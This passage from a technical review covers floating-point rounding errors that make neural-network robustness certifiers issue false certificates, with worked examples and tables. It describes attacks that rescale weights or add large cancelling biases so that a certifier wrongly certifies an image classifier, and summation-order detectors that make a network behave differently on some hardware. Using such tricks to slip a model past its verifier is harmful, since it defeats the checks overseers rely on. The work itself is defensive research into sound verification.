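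Szász and colleagues' standard may be stricter than a particular certifier needs. It requires bounds that hold for every order the environment could use, and their Order3 network fails it through an order that nobody has observed. Far fewer orders are possible when the network runs on one fixed type of processor with fixed software. Schlögl and colleagues saw no variation between runs on any of their 64 platforms with ordinary processors, so a certifier could try to establish the order once and then use the result for known orders. On a shared graphics chip, more orders are possible, and nobody can list them at present. According to Shanmugavelu and colleagues, the scheduling on these chips is not fully understood, and some misclassifications in their tests appeared only once in a thousand identical runs.

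## False certified radii from Lipschitz bounds and other certificates, 2022–2026

Lipschitz methods are incomplete methods that do most of their computation once per network, whereas bound propagation has to run again for every region. They compute a limit on how fast the network's scores can change anywhere, then certify each input with one division. The slack in these methods depends on the radius, which changes how rounding errors can produce a false certificate.

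### A radius from a margin and a slope

Let $m_j(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class $j$. A Lipschitz constant for this margin is a number $L_j$ such that, for any two inputs,

$$|m_j(x) - m_j(x')| \le L_j\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared differences, rather than the per-pixel limit of the earlier sections. If $m_j(x) > L_j\,\epsilon$ for every rival class, no input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ can bring a margin down to 0. The certified radius is therefore

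$$R = \min_j \frac{m_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

The method finds $L_j$ by multiplying one limit per layer. A weight matrix contributes its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so it contributes a factor of 1. The last layer contributes the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights.

Take a network with two inputs, hidden neurons $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$, and scores $y_1 = 3h_1$ and $y_2 = 4h_2$. The hidden layer stretches a vector by a factor of at most 2. The difference between the output rows is $(-3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the Lipschitz bound on the score difference is $L = 2 \times 5 = 10$. At $x = (1.23, 0.65)$ the scores are 3.69 and 5.20. The second class wins by 1.51, so the certified radius is $1.51/10 = 0.151$.

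The true distance to the decision boundary is larger. Near this input the margin is $8x_2 - 3x_1$, and its steepest slope is $\sqrt{73} \approx 8.54$, so the boundary is 0.177 away. The method underestimates this distance because it combines the maximum stretch of each layer, although no single direction gets the maximum stretch from both.

Rounding can make the certified radius wrong in three ways. The program may compute an $L$ that is too small or a margin at $x$ that is too large, or the deployed network may change class at some nearby $x'$ where the real-valued network does not.

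### Radii that were slightly too large, 2022

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) attacked the computed radius directly. Its simplest target was a linear classifier, which returns the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The certified radius, $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$, is the exact distance to the boundary, so it leaves no margin for rounding error. The attack moves from $x$ straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point perturbations until one changes the class.

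The attack worked on about half of the random classifiers with many inputs. But rounding can also make the attacker's perturbation look shorter than it is. When Jin and colleagues used a rigorous upper bound on the perturbation's length, the success rate fell to about 5%. On linear classifiers trained to separate pairs of MNIST digits, the best rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. Most of the successes therefore depended on how the attacker measured the perturbation, although the upper bound may also have excluded some genuine violations.

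For neural networks they used only the lenient measurement. They increased a perturbation in small steps until the class changed, then tested whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to the perturbation's length. A mixed-integer solver wrongly certified that radius for 1,531 of 9,671 images on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, did so for 53 of 2,078. The network given to β-CROWN had a single hidden neuron and only positive weights, which kept the neuron active, as in Jia and Rinard's network. The result is therefore weak evidence about how β-CROWN performs on networks with many uncertain neurons.

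Jin and colleagues showed that subtracting a small safety constant from every radius is not enough, because the error grows with the number of inputs and the size of the numbers. For a linear classifier with inputs of $3.3 \times 10^9$ and weights of $3.3 \times 10^{-9}$, the computed radius was off by as much as about 1,000. They proposed computing the radius with outward-rounded intervals and reporting the lower end, which reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to 0%. This corrects the radius formula, but it treats the classifier's computed scores as exact and does not account for how the network rounds at other inputs.

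### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

An attacker who chooses the weights can do more damage by making the Lipschitz bound $L$ too small. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found two ways to do this to a certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021.

Leino and colleagues' program estimates operator norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. After each step, the program divides the vector by the sum of its length and $10^{-9}$, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights are very small, the vector's length drops below $10^{-9}$, the division no longer restores it to length 1, and the estimated norm comes out too small.

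To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the changes cancel and the network's scores stay the same. The true product of the norms doesn't meaningfully change either, but the program's estimate became far too small. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

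This was a programming error rather than a rounding error, but extreme weights can produce the same result through rounding alone. With weights of about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, near the bottom of the 32-bit range, the program computed $L = 0$ and certified every input at every radius. A separate mistake, which required no control over the weights, made the program certify at every radius any input whose scores were all equal, although such an input lies on a decision boundary.

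Power iteration has a more basic problem, because it approaches the norm from below. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches from above. It replaces the matrix $M$ by $M^{T}M$ several times, takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and undoes the squaring with further square roots. For the hidden layer of the small example, whose norm is 2, the estimates are:

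| Estimate | Power iteration from $(1, 1)$ | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| second | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| third | 1.997 | 2.001 |

A certifier can stop Gram iteration at any point and still have a valid Lipschitz bound $L$. Stopping power iteration early gives an $L$ that is too small, so the certified radius is no longer guaranteed.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output at a radius $\epsilon$, every input that produces this output keeps its class within $\epsilon$. The program computes with exact fractions, so its arithmetic introduces no uncontrolled rounding. On an MNIST network trained for this kind of certification, it certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, and the unverified program certified 95.76%.

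The proof covers networks of fully connected ReLU layers without biases, and takes a few standard facts about norms as axioms. Its most important limitation, which Tobler and colleagues acknowledge, is that it models the network as computing with real numbers. In the terms of the previous section, their certifier is theoretically sound but not proven to be practically sound.

### Counterexamples on unaltered networks

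$L$ usually overestimates how fast the margin changes, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that this slack is not enough to cover the network's rounding errors. He used the certifier that he had helped to verify.

A short calculation explains why. Suppose rounding changes a margin by at most $e$, and let $g$ be the average slope of the real-valued margin between a certified input $x$ and an input $x'$ at distance $\epsilon$. The certifier accepts $x$ if its computed margin exceeds $L\epsilon$, so the real margin there exceeds $L\epsilon - e$. If the deployed network changes class at $x'$, the real margin there is at most $e$. The margin has then fallen by more than $L\epsilon - 2e$, but it can have fallen by at most $g\epsilon$. It follows that

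$$\epsilon < \frac{2e}{L - g}.$$

The slack is $(L-g)\,\epsilon$, so it shrinks with the radius. For a small enough radius it is smaller than the rounding error, however conservative $L$ is. In the small example, $L - g$ is about 1.46. If rounding changes the margin by at most a millionth, a false certificate is possible only for radii below roughly $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$.

Murray looked for such cases on the three image classifiers from the 2025 work, trained on MNIST, on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10. His search starts from a test image and finds a nearby point with a different class. It then uses binary search along the line between them to find a certified point $x$ and a point $x'$ that the deployed network classifies differently from $x$. Finally, it moves $x$ as far from $x'$ as it can while the certifier still accepts the distance between them. He checked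 every distance and certificate in exact arithmetic.

The search produced 30 counterexamples for each network in each of 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the networks' usual format, the radii were far too small to matter for an image, and in 64-bit they were much smaller still. In 16-bit arithmetic some radii were large enough to matter, as expected, since the unit roundoff is 8,192 times larger than in 32-bit. Each certified point is one that the search moved close to the decision boundary, not an original test image, so the results show that false certificates exist but do not suggest that a user would meet one by accident.

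### The same networks with two added biases

Murray then altered the weights' surroundings rather than the weights. He added a large constant $B$ to every neuron in the last hidden layer and chose the output biases to subtract its effect again. $B$ was $10^6$ for MNIST, $3 \times 10^6$ for Fashion MNIST and $4 \times 10^6$ for CIFAR-10. The certifier notices nothing, because biases cancel when one compares the scores at two inputs, and $L$ depends only on the weights. (The 2025 proof formally excludes biases, but this argument extends its bound to them.)

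When the deployed network adds the constant, it rounds each hidden neuron's value coarsely and loses information. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart near $10^6$ and 1/4 apart near $3 \times 10^6$ and $4 \times 10^6$.

The alteration also works on the two-input network. Add $10^6$ to both hidden neurons, and subtract $3 \times 10^6$ and $4 \times 10^6$ from the scores. Compare $x = (1.23, 0.65)$ with $x' = (1.285, 0.515)$, which is 0.146 away:

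| | At $x$ | At $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Real-valued scores | 3.69 and 5.20 | 3.855 and 4.12 |
| Deployed hidden values, less $10^6$ | 1.25 and 1.3125 | 1.3125 and 1 |
| Deployed scores | 3.75 and 5.25 | 4 and 4 |
| Deployed class | second | first, which wins ties |

The certifier divides the computed margin of 1.5 by 10 and certifies a radius of 0.15. This radius is correct for the real-valued network, which keeps the same class up to a distance of 0.177, but the deployed network changes class within 0.15. The two biases raise the possible size of a false radius from about a millionth to more than a tenth.

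On the full-sized networks, Murray began with test images that the certifier had accepted at the standard radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. He searched for violating inputs only among images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. He refuted the certificates of 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion MNIST images and 370 CIFAR-10 images. These are minimum counts, because failing to find a violating image doesn't prove that none exists.

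A large constant also keeps every neuron in the last hidden layer active, which makes the layer linear. The altered network therefore differs somewhat from the original even in exact arithmetic. This difference does not explain the false certificates, because the certifier issued them for the altered network.

Murray also ran the 8-bit search on the unaltered networks, but his list of known false certificates contains none from it. His repaired certifier, which accounts for 32-bit rounding, provides stronger evidence that the unaltered networks are safe. At the standard radius, it still certifies all but 9 of the MNIST images and all but 67 of the Fashion MNIST images that the old certifier accepted. Rounding could therefore have made at most 9 MNIST and 67 Fashion MNIST certificates false, and possibly none. The evidence is much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the repaired certifier leaves 1,317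 of the old certificates undecided.

This comparison is the best available measurement of how much an attacker gains from controlling a network's parameters. Only two layers of biases differed, while the training data, weights, certifier and radii stayed the same. An attacker who can only choose inputs gets false certificates in 32-bit arithmetic at radii of no practical interest, but one who can also set the biases gets them for real test images at the radii researchers normally report. However, the comparison covers only one alteration. Anyone who inspected the file would also notice a bias of a million, unless the attacker disguised it, as Zombori and colleagues disguised their large weights.

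### The repaired certifier

The repair subtracts an allowance for rounding before comparing the margin with $L\epsilon$. If $\hat m_j(x)$ is the margin that the deployed network computes at $x$, the new condition for every rival class is

$$\hat m_j(x) - L_j\,\epsilon - (E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0.$$

$E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the rounding error of the margin at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it at every other input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The condition needs both bounds because the certificate compares two runs of the network, and each run introduces rounding error.

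Murray computes these terms layer by layer. Let $D_k$ bound the distance between the deployed and real-valued outputs of layer $k$. The input is exact, so $D_0 = 0$, and then

$$D_k = \alpha_k D_{k-1} + \beta_k.$$

The factor $\alpha_k$ is slightly larger than the layer's operator norm and multiplies the error from earlier layers. The term $\beta_k$ covers the new rounding errors. It grows with the unit roundoff $u$, the number $n$ of terms that each neuron adds, and the sizes of the weights, biases and activations. A similar step converts the error in the last hidden layer into an error in the margin.

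For the original two-input network in 32-bit arithmetic, the two allowances total about $10^{-5}$, and the certified radius stays at 0.151 to three digits. With the large biases, they total about 4.2, which exceeds the margin of 1.5, so the certifier correctly certifies no radius. The allowances are larger than necessary, since rounding can change a margin in this network by at most about 0.34 per run.

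The bound assumes that the machine rounds the result of each operation to the nearest representable number and keeps results very close to zero at reduced precision instead of replacing them with 0. It also assumes that activation functions introduce no rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of sigmoid or tanh. Overflow would invalidate the error formula, so the certifier checks that no input within the radius can produce an intermediate result too large for the format.

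Some common software violates these assumptions. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces very small results with 0 in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and provides no supported way to prevent it, so he ran his networks in numpy. He also derived larger error terms that would cover TensorFlow's behaviour, but has not yet machine-checked that extension. The theory still does not cover fused operations, hardware-specific routines or reduced-precision accelerators.

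The repaired certifier rejected every known false certificate that Murray tested, on both the original and the altered networks. On the altered networks it certified no test image at the standard radii. It did not analyse the CIFAR-10 network in 16-bit arithmetic, because it stops whenever $n \cdot u$ reaches 1 in any layer, where the error bound becomes too large to be useful. A CIFAR-10 image has $n = 3072$ input values and the 16-bit unit roundoff is $u = 2^{-11}$, so $n \cdot u = 1.5$. For the smaller MNIST inputs the product is about 0.38, so the certifier runs in 16-bit arithmetic but still certifies nothing.

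Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, has verified the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray developed the proofs in conversation with ChatGPT and formalised them with Claude Code. Because Rocq checks each step, the use of AI matters less than it would for a proof on paper, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statements mean what they should. Murray reports auditing the main definitions and theorems by hand.

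### How many certificates survive

On networks that nobody has tampered with, the repair usually reduces the share of inputs certified only slightly in 32-bit arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified by the old check and by two versions of the new one. The standard version uses only worst-case bounds. The other also runs the network once in 64-bit arithmetic on each input to measure the actual rounding error and activation sizes, which suits a certifier who tests a network before deployment.

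| Network | Radius | Old check | New check, standard | New check with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

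The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the size of the input relative to the radius $\epsilon$, not from the size of the network. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the margin that a certificate needs grows with $\epsilon$. The ratio of input length to $\epsilon$ is about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only about 1 percentage point.

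Murray also measured how the same accounting affects DeepPoly, using GPUPoly, DeepPoly's GPU version. As shipped with its usual front end, GPUPoly certifies a network that runs in 64-bit arithmetic. It can also certify 32-bit execution, but the added rounding terms accumulate through its linear expressions. With those terms, the share of images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust fell from 49.43% to 0.02% on Fashion MNIST and from 97.09% to 90.46% on MNIST.

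Much of that collapse comes from GPUPoly running its own analysis in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray modified it to run the analysis in 64-bit while still accounting for rounding in the network's 32-bit multiplications. The Fashion MNIST figure rose to 17.49%, although this version favours DeepPoly because it underestimates the rounding error from 32-bit additions. His own certifier, using measurements, reached 79.08% on the same network. In another respect the comparison slightly favours his method, because he trained or reused networks designed for Lipschitz certification. Even so, DeepPoly lost most of its certificates on three of the five image networks when it accounted for 32-bit rounding, and neither method certified anything in 16-bit.

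## What conservative arithmetic modelling requires

Jia and Rinard concluded from their attacks that a reliable verifier must model floating-point arithmetic accurately or conservatively, in both the running network and the verifier. Accurate modelling reproduces the machine's results bit for bit, while conservative modelling only needs bounds wide enough to contain every result the deployed arithmetic can produce. Murray's repaired certifier takes the conservative approach for Lipschitz bounds. Bound propagation has much the same requirements.

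### A stated execution

The certifier must first specify which computations the bounds cover. "32-bit arithmetic" is too vague, because a machine may store numbers in one format and add them in another. Many graphics chips multiply 16-bit numbers and accumulate the products in 32-bit. Nvidia's TF32 mode shortens 32-bit inputs to 11 significant binary digits before multiplying, so a network described as 32-bit may run with much coarser multiplications unless someone turns the mode off.

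Many processors can also multiply and add in one step with a single rounding, which is called a fused operation. In the three-digit arithmetic of section 2, $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$ is 0 if the machine first rounds the product to 1.02. A fused operation subtracts 1.02 from the exact product, 1.0201, and returns 0.0001. Later layers can multiply this difference by 10,000, so a neuron could detect fused operations the same way it detects precision.

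Winograd convolution needs an error analysis of its own, because it combines inputs before multiplying them by anything. Its smallest version applies a filter with weights $g_0, g_1, g_2$ to the inputs $d_0, d_1, d_2$ and computes $d_0g_0 + d_1g_1 + d_2g_2$ as the sum of

$$(d_0-d_2)\,g_0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1+d_2)(g_0+g_1+g_2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(d_2-d_1)(g_0-g_1+g_2).$$

Let the filter be $(1, 0, 0)$ and the inputs be $d_0 = 1$, $d_1 = 0$ and $d_2 = 2^{25}$, so the correct output is $d_0 = 1$. A direct sum returns 1 because it multiplies the large input by 0. Winograd convolution in 32-bit arithmetic computes $1 - 2^{25}$, which rounds to $-2^{25}$, then adds two other products of $2^{24}$ each and returns 0. A verifier that models a direct sum would allow almost no error, since the only nonzero product in that sum is 1. Convolution by fast Fourier transform (FFT) also mixes the inputs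 before multiplying, so it needs separate treatment too.

The batch size, the number of inputs processed together, matters because libraries choose their routines partly by the shape of the data. The same software may add numbers in one order for a single image and in another for a hundred. Szász and colleagues therefore considered batch size, precision and the chip when they studied how the environment affects their networks.

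*TAO* proposes a protocol for checking outsourced computations in which whoever runs the network attaches a record of the device type, the versions of the numerical routines and the number formats. A certifier could require the same record. If the operator cannot guarantee a single execution, the record must describe a set of possible executions (for example, every summation order in 32-bit arithmetic, with direct sums only), and the bounds must hold for all of them.

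### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

The verifier has to round outward every number it computes, including the merged weights. In the three-digit example from section 2, the verifier rounded the merged weight $1.0201$ to $1.02$ and concluded that the neuron $u$ is never active. With outward rounding, the merged weight becomes the interval $[1.02, 1.03]$. Its product with 1.6 is at most 1.648, rounded up to 1.65, so $u$ can reach 0.02. The rival class has a score of 0.005, and the verifier correctly returns "unknown".

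Switching a processor between rounding up and rounding down takes time, and some software doesn't allow it. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports an example from PyRAT, a recent verifier that propagates zonotopes. PyRAT rounds outward only in its CPU version. Constant switching slowed this version down, and it settled one of nine small test problems with five minutes allowed for each. The GPU version uses PyTorch, which offers no control over the rounding direction, and gave two wrong answers on the same problems.

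A verifier can avoid the switching by computing in higher precision and adding a proven allowance for its own errors. Murray computes his operator norms this way, in 64-bit arithmetic, and finds it orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions. The allowance is important, however small. *TAO* ignores the rounding in the 64-bit calculations behind its error bounds, which makes little practical difference but would leave a gap in a strict proof.

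None of this accounts for rounding in the network. In the Section 2 example with weights 8 and 0.125, the merged weight is exactly 1, so outward rounding changes nothing and the verifier still misses the deployed value $u = 0.01$. To catch it, the verifier must add an error term after each of the network's operations. Three-digit arithmetic has a unit roundoff of 0.005, or a relative error of up to 0.5% per operation. The first neuron computes $8 \times 1.27 = 10.16$, which can reach 10.211 with this error. Multiplying by 0.125 and allowing another 0.5% gives at most 1.283. After adding the bias of $-1.27$, $u$ can reach about 0.013, so the bound covers the deployed value.

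The verifier has to propagate the error terms through all the layers, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next. It also has to include them in the bounds before it classifies neurons as always or never active. CROWN certified Jia and Rinard's network because it had classified $u$ as never active, although rounding could activate it. Finally, the verifier should not let errors from different neurons cancel unless it can prove that they are equal. The two copied neurons in section 1 are always equal in real arithmetic, but their results may differ if the machine adds their terms in different orders. A zonotope can represent this with a separate noise symbol for each neuron's rounding error.

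### Overflow, NaN and ties

The error formula $\mathrm{fl}(a+b) = (a+b)(1+\delta)$ fails when a result is too large for the format. The largest finite 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504, so computing $60{,}000 + 60{,}000 - 60{,}000$ from left to right gives infinity because the first addition overflows, while subtracting first gives 60,000. An attacker could therefore use overflow to detect the summation order. Subtracting infinity from infinity in a later layer produces a NaN, and a ReLU may turn it into 0 or pass it on, depending on how the software computes the maximum.

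A verifier must check that the partial sums fit in the format, as well as the final sum, because a partial sum can overflow even when the final sum fits. If the verifier doesn't know the order in which the terms are added, it can rule out overflow in every partial sum by checking that the absolute values of the terms, plus an allowance for rounding, add up to less than the largest representable number.

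An interval with an infinite endpoint is a valid bound on a real number. The interval solver in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming*, for instance, encloses a real number that is too large for the format between the largest finite number and infinity. A verifier checking the deployed network should return "unknown" for such an interval, because the machine may continue computing with infinity where the real-valued network has a finite number.

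Rounding can turn a positive margin between two class scores into a tie. Suppose the exact scores are 16,777,217 and 16,777,216. The first class wins by 1 in real arithmetic, but a 32-bit network stores both scores as 16,777,216, and the software then breaks the tie by convention, usually by choosing the class listed first. The verifier must therefore show that the lowest score the machine can compute for the predicted class is strictly greater than the highest it can compute for the rival. Many verifiers bound the difference between the two scores as if it were one more neuron, which gives tighter bounds, as section 1 explained. They can still do this if they add the rounding errors of both scores, since the network computes each score separately.

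### Following a known order

If the deployed network always adds its terms in one known order, a verifier can soundly do the same additions on intervals, as proved in Section 4. The proof also holds if the verifier uses the network's number format and rounds both endpoints to nearest, as the network does, instead of outward. The resulting interval is tighter, and it contains the value the deployed network computes but not necessarily the value exact arithmetic would give.

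One detector from Szász and colleagues' work adds 512 ones, $\omega$ and $-\omega$, where $\omega = 2^{24}$ for 32-bit arithmetic. The exact sum is 512, but a machine that starts from $\omega$, adds the ones individually and then adds $-\omega$ loses every 1 and gets 0. If the verifier follows this order and rounds to nearest, it gets exactly $[0, 0]$. With outward rounding, each 1 leaves the lower bound at $\omega$ and raises the upper bound by 2, so the result is $[0, 1024]$.

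Following the machine's order of additions takes about as much computation as running the network on intervals, but the order is difficult to know and keep fixed. According to *TAO*, fixing it on graphics chips means giving up mature vendor libraries and redesigning the parallel sums by hand. The settings that make PyTorch choose its routines deterministically added only 0.3% to the running time of the language model Qwen3-8B in that paper's tests, but the paper notes that parallel execution can reorder the additions even with such settings on. The verifier can also simplify much less. It cannot regroup terms to cancel a common input, as linear expressions do, without adding error terms for the machine's order.

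### Bounding every order at once

A standard result of numerical analysis gives a bound that doesn't depend on the order. Suppose a machine adds $n$ terms $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with exact sum $s$ and gets $\hat s$. Each addition multiplies its exact result by some $1 + \delta$ with $|\delta| \le u$, where $u$ is the unit roundoff. However the machine groups the terms, it performs $n-1$ additions, so each term passes through at most $n-1$ of them. The computed sum is therefore

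$$\hat s = \sum_i x_i\,(1+\delta_{i,1})(1+\delta_{i,2})\cdots(1+\delta_{i,k_i}), \qquad k_i \le n-1.$$

A product of $m$ such factors lies between $(1-u)^m$ and $(1+u)^m$. The lower end is at least $1 - mu$. For the upper end, $(1+u)(1-u) \le 1$ gives $1+u \le 1/(1-u)$, so

$$(1+u)^m \le \frac{1}{(1-u)^m} \le \frac{1}{1-mu} = 1 + \gamma(m), \qquad \gamma(m) = \frac{mu}{1-mu},$$

provided that $mu < 1$. Each product therefore differs from 1 by at most $\gamma(n-1)$. Adding up the errors gives

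$$|\hat s - s| \le \gamma(n-1) \sum_i |x_i|.$$

*TAO* uses this bound for sums computed one term at a time, but the derivation holds for any grouping, including the parallel ones on GPUs. Sums need no extra allowance for results close to zero, because floating-point addition is exact there unless the machine replaces tiny results with 0. In a neuron, each term is a product of a weight and an activation, which adds one more rounding, so the bound uses $\gamma(n)$ instead of $\gamma(n-1)$, plus a tiny absolute allowance for the products. The same formula covers fused operations, which only leave out roundings, but not Winograd convolution, which computes different products.

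For the detector with 512 ones, $n$ is 514 and the absolute values add up to $2^{25} + 512$. The bound is

$$\frac{513 \times 2^{-24}}{1 - 513 \times 2^{-24}} \times (2^{25} + 512) \approx 1026.$$

The interval runs from about $-514$ to 1538 and contains the hidden value 0. A verifier that uses this bound therefore cannot rule out the bad behaviour, even if it has no information about how the machine adds.

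| Method | Interval for the detector | Contains 0? |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic with outward rounding | $[512, 512]$ | no |
| 32-bit replay of the order that starts with $\omega$ | $[0, 0]$ | yes |
| Same order with outward rounding | $[0, 1024]$ | yes |
| Bound for every order | $[-514, 1538]$ | yes |
| Results that some grouping really produces | $0$ to $682$ | yes |

The last row comes from choosing the groups of ones carefully. If the machine adds three ones first and then adds the 3 to $\omega$, the sum $\omega + 3$ is a tie that rounds up to $\omega + 4$, which is 1 more than the exact sum. It can do this 170 times and add the remaining two ones at the end. So the bound for every order is about three times as wide as the range it has to cover.

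For an ordinary sum of 512 terms of size 0.01, the absolute values add up to 5.12, and the bound on rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.000156. The detector's sum has roughly the same number of terms, but its bound is more than six million times larger. The formula produces wide bounds where large numbers cancel, without the verifier having to identify an attack.

*TAO* also offers a narrower, probabilistic error bound, whose factor grows with the square root of the number of additions. With the paper's settings, the factor is about $4u\sqrt{n-1}$, and the bound should hold with at least 99.93% probability. This works for the paper's purpose, where the network is fixed and public and the suspect is whoever runs it, but it would be unsafe for an untrusted network. For the 512 ones, the bound allows an error of about 181, so the hidden value 0 lies far outside the interval $[331,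 693]$. The probability calculation assumes that rounding errors partly cancel, but the detector's creator has arranged for all 512 errors to have the same sign.

### Why sorting does not find the worst order

A verifier could in principle narrow the interval by finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Trying all of them is hopeless for sums of realistic length, since even ten different terms can be grouped in 34,459,425 ways. It would be convenient if sorting the terms always produced the extremes, but Szász and colleagues showed that it doesn't. A sum of four terms is enough to see why. Let the terms be $\omega$, 2, 1 and $-\omega$ in 32-bit arithmetic, with exact sum 3:

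| Order | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing value | $\omega,\ 2,\ 1,\ -\omega$ | 4 |
| Increasing value | $-\omega,\ 1,\ 2,\ \omega$ | 3 |
| Decreasing size | $\omega,\ -\omega,\ 2,\ 1$ | 3 |
| Increasing size | $1,\ 2,\ \omega,\ -\omega$ | 4 |
| Unsorted | $\omega,\ 1,\ 2,\ -\omega$ | 2 |

Swapping $\omega$ and $-\omega$ where they are tied in size also gives 3 or 4. A verifier that tried every sorted order would therefore compute a lower bound of 3 for the sum, so an attacker could make the network misbehave when the sum is 2.

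Sorting fails because the rounding error from adding a term depends on the running total. Adding 1 to $\omega$ gives $\omega$, which is 1 too low, but adding 1 to $\omega + 2$ gives $\omega + 4$, which is 1 too high. The running total depends on all the earlier terms and how each addition was rounded. Moving one term can reverse the rounding of many later additions, so comparing terms two at a time isn't enough to find the best order.

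Szász and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that finding the extreme result is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method could do it quickly for every long sum. They cite work from 2000 by Kao and Wang on the related problem of finding the order with the smallest guaranteed error, which is NP-hard when the sum has both positive and negative terms. The conjecture seems plausible, but the hardness of that problem doesn't automatically imply that finding the order with the largest actual error is also hard.

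### What the cheap bound gives up

Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation than theoretical soundness. This is probably right if the verifier must find the tightest possible interval, but soundness only requires an interval that is wide enough. If $|h_i|$ is at most $H_i$ over the region, the sum of absolute terms is at most $\sum_i |w_i| H_i$, which takes one more weighted sum per neuron to compute. A verifier based on plain intervals could add this in roughly the time of one more pass through the network. The order-independent bound therefore makes practical soundness possible without much more computation, although the verifier will return "unknown" more often.

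How much more often this happens depends on the network's depth. Suppose each of the 512 terms in the ordinary sum is a weight of 0.05 times an activation of 0.2, and every layer has 512 such neurons. If a verifier stores only an interval for each neuron, it has to assume that all the errors in a layer push the next layer's sums the same way. The error can then grow by a factor of $512 \times 0.05 = 25.6$ per layer. Even without new rounding errors, 0.000156 becomes 0.004 after one more layer, 0.10 after two and 2.6 after three, which may exceed the margin between two classes.

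Most of that growth is an artefact of the intervals. If the signs of the weights are random, the operator norm of such a layer is only about 2.3, so the length of the error vector grows by at most that factor. This is one reason Murray's certifier, which propagates a length instead of separate intervals, keeps most of its certificates in 32-bit arithmetic.

*TAO* compares theoretical error bounds for single operations with measured differences between four Nvidia graphics chips, which suggests how loose the bounds are. In BERT-large, a language model, 80% of the operations had an average measured error of at most $10^{-6}$, while the most common size of the theoretical error was $10^{-3}$. The gap for Qwen3-8B was also a factor of 100 to 1,000. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, both kinds of error were around $10^{-5}$. These ratios overstate the looseness somewhat, because the worst order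 on the worst input could produce larger errors than those measured between four chips on ordinary inputs. *TAO* does not propagate its bounds from one operation to the next, and calls doing so impractical for deep models.

*TAO* also reports an experiment in which an attacker could alter the result of each operation by any amount within the theoretical bound, and tried to change the model's answer to a chosen alternative. With the deterministic bounds, this worked for BERT-large in 58.6% of attempts when the alternative was among the closest rivals, and in 14.6% when it was among the most distant. The rates were between 6.4% and 12.6% for Qwen3-8B and 0% for ResNet-152. If altered results within the bounds can change the answer, a verifier that allows those results has to return "unknown", even when the region consists of a single input. A verifier using these simple conservative bounds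 would therefore return "unknown" for many ordinary BERT-large predictions.

The error bound grows as precision falls. In IEEE 16-bit arithmetic the unit roundoff is $2^{-11}$, so for the ordinary sum of 512 terms $\gamma(511)$ is about 0.33, and the error bound is 1.7 for a sum of 5.12. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, $mu$ is greater than 1 and the formula gives no bound.

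Much of this loss is avoidable if the certifier has more information about the execution. Suppose the machine multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32-bit and rounds only the total to 16-bit. The products are exact in the wider format, and the error bound falls from 1.7 to about 0.0027. Partial information about the order of addition also helps. If the machine adds the terms in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, each of the 512 terms passes through only 9 additions instead of up to 511. The certifier can then use $\gamma(9)$, which in 32-bit arithmetic is about 57 times smaller than the factor for an unknown order, regardless of which terms form the pairs.

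### What researchers have built

The most established conservative verifiers descend from DeepZ and DeepPoly, which use Miné's error terms. ERAN, ETH Zürich's collection of these tools, is to Murray's knowledge the only public alternative to his own certifier that accounts for floating-point execution and has handled networks of similar size. One of its tools, GPUPoly, lost most of its certificates on several of Murray's networks once it accounted for 32-bit rounding.

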